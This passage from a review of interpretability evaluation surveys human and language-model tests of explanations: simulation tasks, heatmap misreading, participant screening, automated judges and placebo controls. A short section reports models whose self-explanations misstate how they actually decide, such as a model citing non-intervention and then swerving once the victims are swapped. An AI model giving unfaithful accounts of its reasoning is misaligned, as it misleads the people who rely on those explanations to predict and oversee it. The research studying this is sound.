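After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the model used. Of the 23 who had reached 80% with fully correct heatmaps, only 12 named the rule, peaks and valleys, while nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Participants who named the rule usually predicted well when the heatmaps were fully correct (12 of 14 reached 80%), but less often when the heatmaps were 85% correct (eight of 17).

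One possible reason is that people can use a rule without being able to put it into words. The wrong descriptions support this. They included the curve's overall trend, how much it varied and the position of the highlighted area. By design, none of these should distinguish Class A from Class B, so nobody could reliably score 80% by using them. The nine participants must have used something closer to the true rule than what they wrote, or described that rule too vaguely for it to count. Someone who wrote "trend", for example, might have meant that the curve rose and fell under the highlight.

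Alternatively, participants may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding how the model decides. They could look only at the highlighted part and learn from the feedback which shapes go with which class. Their predictions would then be right as long as the heatmap was correct.

The experiment can't distinguish between these two interpretations. Repeating the test without heatmaps wouldn't help, because even someone who knew the rule would struggle to find the right peak. Asking people to draw a curve that the model would put in Class A might work better, since it requires neither words nor a heatmap.

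Some participants may not have connected the heatmap with the curve. About one in nine described only the highlighting, writing for example that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to who had understood. Of the people shown fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those shown 70% correct heatmaps and 37% of those shown 55% correct heatmaps, although almost nobody in these two groups could predict its decisions well. Ratings correlated with accuracy mainly in the group with fully correct heatmaps (.28 to .43). Even in that group, ratings were only weakly related to accuracy among people who scored below 80%.

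*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) shows directly that people use shortcuts to predict a model's decisions. In the study, 24 students thought aloud while predicting how models would classify wines and mushrooms. One type of explanation gave a weight to multiply by each property, such as a wine's alcohol content. Some students skipped the multiplication and only remembered which properties counted for or against a class. In a counterfactual task, the students had to change one property so that the model would decide differently. Some reused a change from an earlier question, whether or not it suited the new one.

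In a larger experiment with 340 people, participants were worse at working out how to change a model's decision (counterfactual tasks) than at predicting it (forward simulation). Someone who remembers only that alcohol counts in a wine's favour can often predict the decision, but to change it, they also need to know how much alcohol is enough.

### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its own answers, and these explanations often imply how it would answer other questions. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) based a counterfactual simulation test on this idea in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then leading models.

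The model first answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then writes related questions, such as the one about penguins. For each of them, crowdworkers decide what answer the explanation implies, or that it implies none. The researchers drop the questions without an implied answer and put the rest to the original model. *Precision* is the share of these on which the model gives the answer that people inferred:

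precision = matching answers / questions with an implied answer

If people can infer an answer to six out of ten questions and the model gives that answer to five of the six, precision is 83%. An explanation can have high precision by implying very little, so Chen and colleagues also measure *generality*, which is one minus the average similarity between the questions whose answers the explanation implies. "Humans don't eat meat" is a more general explanation than "Muslims don't eat pork" because it implies answers to more varied questions.

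On yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80%. In one failure, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people there rarely eat pork, but then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. To check that the measure could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. Precision did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to give explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict.

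A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because people might have predicted many of the answers without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added that baseline, but used five language models instead of people to make the predictions. The predictors saw, for example, how a model had diagnosed one heart patient, then predicted its diagnosis of a similar patient, first without the model's explanation and then with it. The two patients differed in at most two details, and both came from real data.

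Mayne and colleagues calculate the share of baseline errors that the explanations remove, using the same formula as for two-choice tests. It ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 models. But about 5% to 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it avoids intervening when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men.

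Explanations helped people much less in a study of yes-or-no questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference that could be chance in a study this small. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

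The volunteers did best when a follow-up question depended on something the explanation had stated. Convincing but irrelevant details in other explanations misled them. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. Accuracy rose by about 15 points for the stronger model and 30 for the weaker one. These gains aren't directly comparable with the volunteers', because the language models first classified each question as answerable or not, while the volunteers always had to guess. Some of the improvement may have come from the language models attempting more questions.

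### Highlighted sentences and the model's own reasoning

Hong and Roth later compared different kinds of explanation in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026). Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. In the main experiment, another language model, GPT-5-mini, was given a model's answer to one question and predicted that model's answer to a second question about the same passage. It did this with and without an explanation of the first answer.

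Some of the explanations were *verbalised attributions*. A program makes these by altering parts of the passage to find which most affect the answer, then putting the result into a fixed sentence that begins "The model mainly relies on". The others were *self-generated rationales*, written by the model either as step-by-step reasoning before its answer or as a justification afterwards. The table shows how many more answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly with each kind, across the three models.

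| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 18 to 24 |
| Most influential sentence, in a fixed template | 10 to 17 |
| Justification written after the answer | 3 to 4 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | About 2 |
| Most influential word or phrase, in a fixed template | −1 to 1 |

More fluent explanations weren't more helpful. The reworded attributions read more naturally than the fixed template, but helped far less than the template did when it contained a whole sentence. Single words or phrases were almost useless, probably because they gave too little context.

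Step-by-step reasoning also helped most when a different language model, DeepSeek-R1, predicted the answers of one of the three models. But this advantage may not hold for other tasks. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, language models predicted yes-or-no answers about equally well with step-by-step reasoning and with justifications written after the answer.

Reasoning can also help a predictor without revealing much about the model. One question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded, but the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a date. After seeing reasoning that pointed out the mismatch, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The reasoning contained most of the solution, so it would have helped GPT-5-mini predict any model that read the passage carefully.

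Hong and Roth tested this by using one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers. Reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the reasoning coming from the model being predicted.

Mayne and colleagues found an even smaller advantage for a model's own explanations. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, and kept roughly 88% to 95% of the benefit. A model's own explanation seems to contain some information specific to that model, but most of the benefit doesn't depend on it. The explanations may help the predictor do the task itself, or the models may make decisions in similar ways.

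Hase and Bansal tried to remove this problem by including equal numbers of right and wrong decisions. A similar solution here would be to use only follow-up questions on which two models disagree. An explanation that merely helped the predictor find the correct answer could then improve predictions of one model only by worsening predictions of the other.

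## Experts, crowdworkers and language models as evaluators

Participants in these tests have included students, crowdworkers, neural-network researchers and the tests' designers. In several recent studies, language models took the tests instead of people. Scores depend partly on who takes the test, so a high score may be weaker evidence than it seems that an explanation is understandable.

### Does expertise help?

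In a second experiment, Borowski and colleagues compared 10 experts with 13 lay people. The experts at least knew the type of neural network in the test. With the lay people, the researchers avoided technical terms and spoke of the "favorite images" of a "computer program". They expected the experts to do better, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = .44).

This doesn't show that the groups were equally good. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval for the gap between them that runs from about half a standard deviation in favor of one group to 1.2 standard deviations in favor of the other. If the true gap were 1.2 standard deviations, the average member of the better group would outscore nearly nine out of ten people in the other. Dividing the experts by experience didn't settle the question either, partly because some subgroups contained only one person.

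Knowledge of neural networks may also be the wrong expertise for this task, since it doesn't obviously help anyone see that two photographs both show snouts. Knowledge of the subject matter is more likely to help. Hoyle and colleagues found that one model's score on a word-intrusion test rose when they excluded people who didn't know the words. But technical experience may matter when the intruder is similar to the other items, as in *CRAFT*, where machine-learning experts did better than lay people.

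Scores can change between experiments even without a clear difference in expertise. Participants given nine strongly and nine weakly activating synthetic images as references scored 82% in Borowski and colleagues' first experiment and 72% in the second. Scores with photographs hardly changed (92% and 91%). All ten participants in the first experiment were experts, but experts and lay people did about equally well in the second. The two experiments also tested different channels, and the first included nine that the researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret, although these were only slightly easier than the rest. Whatever the cause, the drop equals the ten-point difference between models that Zimmermann and colleagues later decided would matter.

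Expertise might matter more for medical text. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained an SAE on a medical search system's text representations. A language model described each latent, and five medical experts read the description and a passage, then rated from 1 to 4 whether the passage would activate the latent. Their averaged ratings were correct for 27 of 30 passages. In all three errors, the passage activated the latent but the experts' ratings predicted it would not.

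The conditions were favourable because the researchers drew the 30 latents from the 60 with the highest automated scores and averaged five people's ratings, which cancels out some individual mistakes. The clinicians also work with Doctolib, which employs Bouchacourt and Brison. With only 30 passages, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%.

No lay people took the test, so it doesn't show how much medical knowledge contributed. One passage in the paper activates a latent for kidney stones, but its opening refers to them only by the medical term "urolithiasis" and as "stone episodes". A lay person might miss the topic, which a doctor would recognise at once. For another latent, described as "bone", lay people would probably do nearly as well as doctors.

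### Who is left after screening

Online studies attract some people who click at random to collect the payment. To guard against this in their 2023 comparison of nine vision models, Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers from six mainly English-speaking countries who had completed at least 2,000 approved tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. Participants had to solve practice trials before they could start. The 40 real trials were mixed with five *catch trials*, questions with a fairly obvious answer, and the researchers rejected anyone who missed more than one of these. They also rejected people who spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions or finished everything in under 135 seconds, less than three seconds per trial.

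These checks work mainly in combination, because someone who guesses at random still has a 19% chance of getting at least four of the five catch trials right.

The researchers collected 133,310 responses and rejected 57,310. They rejected 10,570 of these only because a technical problem had let the same people take part more than once. The other 46,740, or 35% of all responses, failed at least one other check. In Borowski and colleagues' two laboratory experiments, by contrast, participants missed only 15 of 916 catch trials, and none were excluded for it.

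The scores of around 80% in the 2023 study therefore come from experienced, attentive crowdworkers who had grasped the task. Whether that is the right group depends on why the others failed the checks. Suppose 60 out of 100 people pass the checks and score 80%, and the other 40 score 55%, so the average for everyone is 70%. If the 40 were careless, 80% is the better estimate of how understandable the explanations are. If they were trying but found the task confusing, 80% exaggerates how many people the explanations would help.

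Screening participants makes sense when comparing two models, because careless answers pull both scores towards 50% and shrink any difference between them. Zimmermann and colleagues also published the rejected responses, so other researchers can check how much the scores depend on the exclusions.

Researchers could also remove bad data by dropping answers that people were unsure about. This might have worked for photographs in the 2023 study, where confident answers were right more often for almost all the models. With synthetic images, confident answers were right more often for two models at most.

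The people who pass can also differ a lot from one another. Baer and colleagues' participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, but even with fully correct heatmaps they tended to score either high or close to chance, so an average score would describe few of them.

### Researchers as their own participants

Researchers who take their own tests don't have to worry about careless participants. Zimmermann and colleagues ran a pilot study with the paper's first authors and other members of their laboratory. They considered the data reliable because everyone understood the task. Scores on two of the models, GoogLeNet and a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately misleading images, differed by ten percentage points on average.

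The researchers used this result to decide how many units to test in the main study. In that study, which used crowdworkers, they found no practically relevant difference between any of the nine models. The pilot result may have differed because the selection of units was unusual, or because people who work with these networks every day notice things that crowdworkers don't. The pilot alone would have given the wrong impression of how much the models differ for ordinary participants.

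Researchers also have an interest in the outcome. Paulo and Belrose were the human participants in their own odd-one-out test, and their high scores support their argument that people can recognise a latent's pattern without a written explanation. Even if they answered honestly, outsiders' scores would be more convincing.

*Blinding*, which means hiding from the evaluators which method produced which explanation, stops them from favouring a method by name. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) used it to compare a new way of making synthetic images with two older ones. Four people and two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, saw sets of four images for 100 SAE features. They described what the images had in common and rated from 1 to 4 how clear it was. The people and both language models rated the new method highest. Even with blinding, someone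 who has spent months developing a method may still recognise its images.

### How far people agree

If two people draw different conclusions from the same explanation, at least one of them has misunderstood it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, therefore includes agreement between people among its measures of interpretability. It suggests Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

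κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each answered at random but kept their own proportion of yes and no answers. The formula has the same form as the guessing correction. Suppose two people each say that a latent is inactive for 80% of passages. They would agree on 68% by chance, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69.

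To measure agreement, Paulo and Belrose instead had two people take the odd-one-out test on the same 40 latents and calculated the correlation between their scores for each latent. The correlation was 0.87, which means that the latents one person found hard were mostly hard for the other too.

That correlation is surprisingly high, because each person answered only three to five questions per latent. With four questions, a latent's score can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, so luck alone should often give the two people different scores. If both people saw the same questions, an unusually obvious intruder would have raised both scores and made the correlation higher. Two strangers might also agree less than two people who have spent a long time looking at latents.

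People can also agree on a wrong answer, as nearly all of Chang and colleagues' workers did when they picked "taxis".

### Programs that compare images

Human tests are too expensive to run on whole networks. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000.

*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* describes a simple program that replaces the participant in a two-choice test. The program uses another network's representations of the images to calculate how similar each query is to each of the nine strongly activating reference photographs, then picks the query with the closest match.

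The program's choices matched people's moderately well in the early layers of ResNet-50, where agreement reached 0.71 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower in later layers, where units tend to respond to objects rather than to colours and textures. Unlike human participants, the program doesn't use the weakly activating references, so it can't choose by ruling out the wrong query.

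*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a better substitute, an automated score for single units that correlates well with people's scores. According to the Brendel Group's project page, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the score also reproduces the human ranking of the vision models from the 2023 study.

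But an automated score that matches human scores also reproduces their faults. In the two-choice test, people could sometimes choose correctly by elimination, and they did so more often on ResNet-50 than on ViT-B/32. A program that predicted their scores perfectly would give ResNet-50 the same undeserved advantage.

The problem would get worse if developers trained networks to raise the automated score. The 2024 paper opens by observing that "whatever we can measure at scale, we can optimize". If the score depends on how similar a unit's strongest images look, training could favour units whose strongest images all have a green background, even if people found those units no easier to understand. Developers would need a new human test to notice this, because the old human scores came from networks not trained to raise the automated score.

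*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses user studies to check three computed measures separately against human judgments: how clear the common theme of a set of examples is, how similar two concepts are, and whether a set of examples contains more than one theme.

### Language models as judges

Language models can replace people in tests that use text. Paulo and Belrose gave their odd-one-out test to several models and compared the models' scores for 56 latents with a human participant's. They also tried a much smaller model that only measures how similar the passages are.

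| Judge | Correlation with the human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32b | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70b | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8b | 0.64 |
| Small similarity model | 0.48 |

For Claude, the rank correlation was 0.85. On the smaller set of 40 latents, Claude's scores correlated 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. The two people's scores correlated 0.87 with each other, so Claude agreed with the first person about as well as the second person did, but agreed much less with the second. Chance can account for some of the gap, since with 40 latents the 95% confidence interval for the 0.69 correlation runs from about 0.48 to 0.82.

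Some of the language models agreed with one another more than with people. The correlation between Claude and QwQ was 0.91. This may mean that language models answer in similar ways, but their scores are also less affected by chance, because they answered 100 questions per latent and the person answered 10 to 20.

Two sets of scores can be highly correlated and still differ. If a judge scored exactly 20 percentage points below people on every latent, the correlation would be perfect. Claude scored lower than the human participant on most latents. Paulo and Belrose welcome this because it suggests that the model isn't finding complicated patterns that people would miss.

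Stronger judges might overestimate what people understand. For example, a language model that knows Finnish would easily interpret a latent that responds to Finnish legal terms and give it a high score, but most English-speaking participants would find it opaque. In Hong and Roth's prediction study, explanations helped two language models far more than they helped volunteers, although the tasks were not quite the same.

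### The same answers from different cues

A high correlation also doesn't show that the judge and the person noticed the same things. The passages for a clear latent usually share several cues. For example, passages about months contain the names of months, capital letters and often numbers. A person might recognise the months while a program looks for a capital letter next to a number. Both would do well on this latent and badly on one whose passages have nothing in common, so their scores would correlate. To find out which cue each one uses, a researcher needs questions on which the cues lead to different answers.

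*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three human judges. For each of 30 latents, each person studied passages that activated it, summarised the pattern in a sentence and predicted which of 15 new passages would also activate it. GPT-5-mini did the same prediction task using summaries from another language model. On average, it agreed with each person on 97.3% of the predictions.

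Some of these predictions were easy. In one published example, the summary describes a latent that responds to words for round shapes. Several of the 15 passages contain "circular" or "round", while most of the others are about unrelated subjects such as Facebook or American football. Any reader would give nearly the same answers. Only one passage, about the "eleventh round" of a racing series, could distinguish a judge that understood the summary from one that only searched for the word "round".

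GPT-5-mini agreed with people on nearly every prediction, but the correlation between its scores for the latents and theirs averaged only 0.74 (range 0.63 to 0.86). This can happen because scores on these SAEs averaged about 92%, which leaves little variation between latents. With 15 passages per latent, one different prediction changes a score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5-mini disagreed with the three people on only 10, 15 and 11 of their 450 predictions, but that was enough to change the order of some latents. GPT-5-mini is therefore better for estimating an SAE's average score than for identifying which of its latents people find hardest.

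Jin and colleagues repeated the automated test with GPT-5. GPT-5 and the original model ranked five types of SAE in the same order, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 between their scores. Since both models come from the same developer, they could share mistakes that this comparison would not reveal.

How much judges agree also depends on what they read. Bouchacourt and Brison had three language models predict the activations of the same medical latents. The correlations between the models' predictions ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 when the models read descriptions, but only from 0.17 to 0.56 when they read example passages. Judges agree more when given a description partly because they don't have to interpret the examples themselves, so if the description is wrong, they may all make the same mistake.

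### Scoring an explanation without reading it

Most automated methods for scoring latents have a language model make predictions from a written explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the research group EleutherAI cut the cost of these scores about 150-fold, which made large studies affordable. The savings came partly from replacing predictions of how strongly each token activates a latent with simpler questions.

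Chen (2026) asked in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* whether a judge could score well on such tests using only clues in how the questions are built. In one test, called *fuzzing*, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen examined 1,001 runs of this test on 500 latents of GPT-2, an older language model, from the public website Neuronpedia. The site doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them.

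Passages that did not activate the latent had 3.6 marked tokens on average, while those that did had 1.9. The software that builds the questions caused this difference. It marks only tokens with a fairly strong activation in activating passages, but it decides how many tokens to mark in the other passages by counting every active token, including the weak ones.

Chen wrote a rule that is given the number of marks in each non-activating passage and answers "yes" to any passage with a different number. It scored 97%, averaged over the two kinds of passage, while the language models given the explanations scored 84%. A version that worked out the number from the passages still scored about 90%.

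The language models had not necessarily used this shortcut. When Chen rebuilt the questions so that both kinds of passage had similar marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, but Llama 3.1 70B's score hardly changed. Another judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used a different clue, whether the middle token was marked. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage when that token was unmarked. Those passages may also have been harder to judge, although Llama was only about four points less likely to accept them.

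Judges who predict the activation of each token can also use position as a clue. The software cuts most passages so that the strongest activation falls in the middle, as it did in 91% of the activating passages. Chen trained a small model to score such passages without explanations, and it reached 83% of the score of the same model trained with them.

The 83% shows that a high score is possible without an explanation, so a high score isn't enough to show that an explanation is good. Explanations can still matter to a model that has them. When Chen gave the model trained with explanations blank ones instead, it lost more than half of its score, so it had learned to use them.

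Chen also tested whether the position clue changes which latents score best and found no evidence that it does, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect. When Chen added a position clue to about half of the latents, the test missed it in all 200 attempts.

As a remedy, Chen proposes two requirements. The judge must beat every simple rule that ignores the explanation, and it must lose this advantage when given the explanation of a different latent. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, met both on newly cut passages in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Its predictions correlated 0.33 with the true activations when it had the right explanation and 0.01 when it had a wrong one.

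Researchers could also test people with swapped explanations. Participants who read "this latent responds to car wheels" before a test on a latent that responds to snouts should score no better than chance. If they scored 65%, the researchers would know that something other than the explanation was helping them.

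## How the way an explanation is shown changes the score

Scores can change when researchers alter what is on the screen, even with the same model and participants. For example, a two-choice test can show one reference image or nine, and a heatmap can use colours or bars. Several experiments have measured the effects of such choices.

### One reference image or nine

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues tested all 23 participants on four displays, which showed either one or nine strongly activating reference images, with or without the same number of weakly activating ones. The researchers rotated the units between displays so that the easy units didn't always appear in the same display.

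| References | Score with photographs | Score with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly activating image | 73% | 64% |
| Nine strongly and nine weakly activating images | 91% | 72% |

The fuller display raised d′, calculated with the two-choice formula, from 0.87 to 1.90 for photographs but only from 0.51 to 0.82 for synthetic images. This may be because a single photograph of a dog on a lawn could suggest that the unit responds to dogs, grass or the colour brown, and eight more photographs rule out most of these possibilities. Synthetic images of one unit may be too similar to rule out as many.

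Photographs led by 9 points with one image and by 19 with the full set, so the display also affects comparisons between types of explanation.

Weakly activating images can help people understand a unit. For example, one unit in the first experiment seemed to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes. Someone who saw only its strongly activating images might conclude that it responds to any stripes, and the weakly activating ones would correct this. But the same images also let people rule out the wrong query without understanding the unit. Three participants said these images were important to their decisions, which fits both explanations. Taking the wrong query from the middle of the ranking, as suggested earlier, would help tell these explanations apart.

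Weakly activating images can also confuse people. For another unit, both sets of synthetic images contained eye-like shapes, and the correct query, a frog, looked a little like each set.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested the effects of varying the length and complexity of explanations written as rules. The rules were about invented aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A system recommended meals to the aliens in one version and medicines in the other. A rule might link rainy weather and a grumpy alien to dairy or vegetables.

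The rules stayed on the screen while participants answered three kinds of question. In forward simulation, they chose a meal that would satisfy the alien. In verification, they checked whether a given meal would satisfy it. In counterfactual questions, they decided whether the answer would change if one observation, such as the weather, were different.

The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long over a question. The table shows how changes to the rules affected the time people took to answer correctly.

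| Change to the rules | Extra time |
|---|---|
| One more line | About 1 second |
| One more term in each rule's outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | About 6 seconds |
| Concepts defined separately instead of written out in the rules | 8 to 13 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 1 to 2 seconds (not statistically significant) |

People were slower when the rules defined terms separately, which surprised the researchers. They had expected people to be faster if, for example, the rules defined "bad day" once as "rainy and grumpy" and then used the name. But a reader who sees the name has to look up its definition, while a reader of the longer rule can work out the answer in one place.

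None of these changes reliably affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Accuracy was much lower in pilot studies where participants had a time limit or were asked to hurry. If the researchers had recorded only accuracy in the main experiment, they might have concluded that rule complexity made no difference.

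People were less accurate on counterfactual questions than on forward simulation, even though someone guessing would get half of the counterfactual questions right. They also took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer them. Complexity had similar effects for all three types of question.

Participants mostly gave higher difficulty ratings where response times were longer. But the ratings may partly reflect pay, since crowdworkers who finish sooner earn more per hour.

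Extra detail can also help. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation for a model's house-price predictions, one giving single values and the other giving intervals. A counterfactual describes how a change to the house would change the prediction. Only the intervals significantly improved people's understanding of the model compared with no explanation. This doesn't show that intervals are better than single values, because the single values may have narrowly missed significance. Intervals also contain more information, so any advantage might come from that rather than from the format.

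### Misreading heatmaps

Researchers often explain a model's decision about a text with a heatmap, which colours each word according to its influence on the model. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read these heatmaps as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from reviews, with the words in random shades of red, and asked them to rate how important one word in each sentence was to the model, from 1 to 7. Because the shades were random, a word's length or meaning should not have affected the ratings.

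The shade had by far the largest effect on ratings, but they also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were also higher in short sentences and for words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. People seem to have confused how important a word was to the model's output with how important it would have been to them. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they couldn't see why it would be important.

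Word length affected the ratings in two further studies, one in German and one with importance scores calculated from a real model. The effect of emotional words appeared in only one of the two studies that tested it.

Replacing the colours with bars removed the effect of word length, because every bar had the same width. But most other distortions remained, and people gave lower ratings overall. The researchers also tried adjusting the colours to cancel the distortions they had measured. This stopped ratings from drifting during the experiment but distorted the effect of word length in a new way.

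The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. With random colours, the rating of a word such as "York" moved towards the importance of "New" before it, because the two form a phrase. Unrelated neighbours had the opposite effect, so a word seemed less important next to a more strongly coloured one. Neighbours affected ratings in a different pattern when the colours came from a real model, so a designer couldn't easily correct for the effect in advance.

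These experiments measured perceived importance, so they don't show how much misreading a heatmap would lower a forward simulation score. But they suggest that a low score could also come from people misjudging which words the heatmap marks as important, even when the heatmap is accurate and the model's behaviour is simple.

### Concepts with and without highlights

Highlights can give away the intruder in an odd-one-out test, but they are meant to show which part of an input matters. In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether highlights make an image classifier's features seem clearer. For each of 200 SAE latents, they showed ten strongly activating images in two versions, one with highlighted copies below the images and one without. Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable and consistent the pattern was, from 1 to 5. Nobody saw both versions of the same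 latent.

Highlights raised the ratings by about half a point on average for latents in an early layer, and by less for those in a late layer. The largest increases included 2.5 points for a latent that responds to upward curves and 3 points for one that responds to a background. The increase for curves makes sense, because a curve is hard to notice in a cluttered photograph.

However, the published comparison covers only latents with an average rating of 2.5 or less without highlights. Some of these were probably rated low by chance, because only about four people rated each version. A latent that a large group would rate 3 on average might get 2.5 from four people, and another four would probably rate it higher even without highlights. The half-point increase therefore probably overstates the benefit of highlights. Results for all 200 latents would avoid this problem but, like other ratings,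 wouldn't show whether people had identified the right pattern.

### Placebo explanations

An explanation gives people information about the model, but it also gives them more to look at, which could itself make them more attentive or more confident. To separate these effects, researchers can use a *placebo explanation*, which looks like a real one but contains no useful information about the model. Any difference between the results with a real explanation and with a placebo comes from the content, while comparing the placebo with no explanation measures the effect of having an explanation present.

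Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, used placebos in an experiment with 796 crowdworkers. Each trial showed explanations of two models that predict the prices of Airbnb listings, and participants chose the model they thought would be more accurate in practice. One model had learned from New York listings and the other from Los Angeles listings. The researchers tested both on New York listings, so the New York model was always the right answer.

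The explanations were bar charts of the features that mattered most, such as the number of bedrooms. Some came from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features. Others showed the weights of ridge or lasso regression, two simple types of model. The placebo charts looked the same but showed random values.

| Explanation | Correct with 19 features in the data | Correct with 27 features in the data |
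|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

With 27 features, SHAP's score is almost 20 points above the 50% expected from guessing but only 9 points above the placebo's. Dinu and colleagues suspect that people in the placebo group chose the model with the smaller displayed error. This would have given the right answer in five of the ten trials with 19 features and six of the ten with 27, very close to the placebo scores. Participants had been told not to rely on the displayed error.

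The placebo also did better than ridge regression with 27 features. Real explanations may have misled people, or the smaller displayed error may have pointed to the right answer less often, because the ridge and lasso charts explained different models from the SHAP charts. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the placebo charts helped or harmed.

Placebos can change how people feel about a model more than how well they understand it. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which placebos increased people's trust in a system or their agreement with it, and notes that very few studies of AI explanations use placebos. Rong and colleagues found that only about half of the studies comparing explanations with placebos or with no explanation reported an increase in trust.

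Real explanations can also change people's impressions without improving their predictions. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a study of 200 people in which explanations affected how predictable a text classifier seemed, but not how accurately people predicted its output. When the researchers made the classifier more random, people predicted its output less accurately but did not find it less predictable.

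*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that text from a language model made people feel they understood charts about AI models better. This was true of all seven kinds of chart. The people who gained most spent, if anything, slightly less extra time on the task, so the gain probably didn't come from more careful reading.

A placebo would help show whether the content of such text matters. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, included one in a study of written explanations of energy forecasts. The real explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and the placebo test indicated that text raised confidence regardless of its content. But the judges were the same two language models that had written the explanations, and people might respond differently.

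### Feedback and practice

Borowski and colleagues showed participants the right answer after every trial. Most participants said they changed their strategy during the experiment, and lay people in particular said the feedback helped them find new strategies. Participants' scores may therefore partly reflect what they learned about the test.

At the end of the first experiment, the researchers repeated six trials with each type of reference and six without references. Scores rose most on the trials without references, where people had no explanation to learn from. Many participants said they remembered the repeated trials, so they may have remembered the answers. Chance may also have contributed, because there were only 60 repeated answers of each type.

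Whether to give feedback depends on the purpose of the test. Feedback suited Borowski and colleagues' aim of measuring people's best performance. But an engineer who uses an explanation at work rarely learns straight away whether each guess was right, so a test without feedback would be more realistic.

People's answers can change with practice even when nobody corrects them. Schuff and colleagues left out a training phase in their 2022 heatmap study to test this. Importance ratings rose throughout the 150 sentences in the first English study and levelled off about halfway through the German one. A study that stopped after 20 sentences would probably have recorded lower ratings for the same heatmaps. Researchers can check for such changes by comparing early trials with late ones.

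### Telling people how to do the task

Instructions can also give participants a strategy. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues showed their volunteers an example in which the images seemed to share the colour black, and explained that black couldn't be the pattern because the highlights would then have covered the whole black area. People who hadn't read this might have made less use of the highlights. The study therefore measured how much highlights help people who have had a short lesson in reading them.

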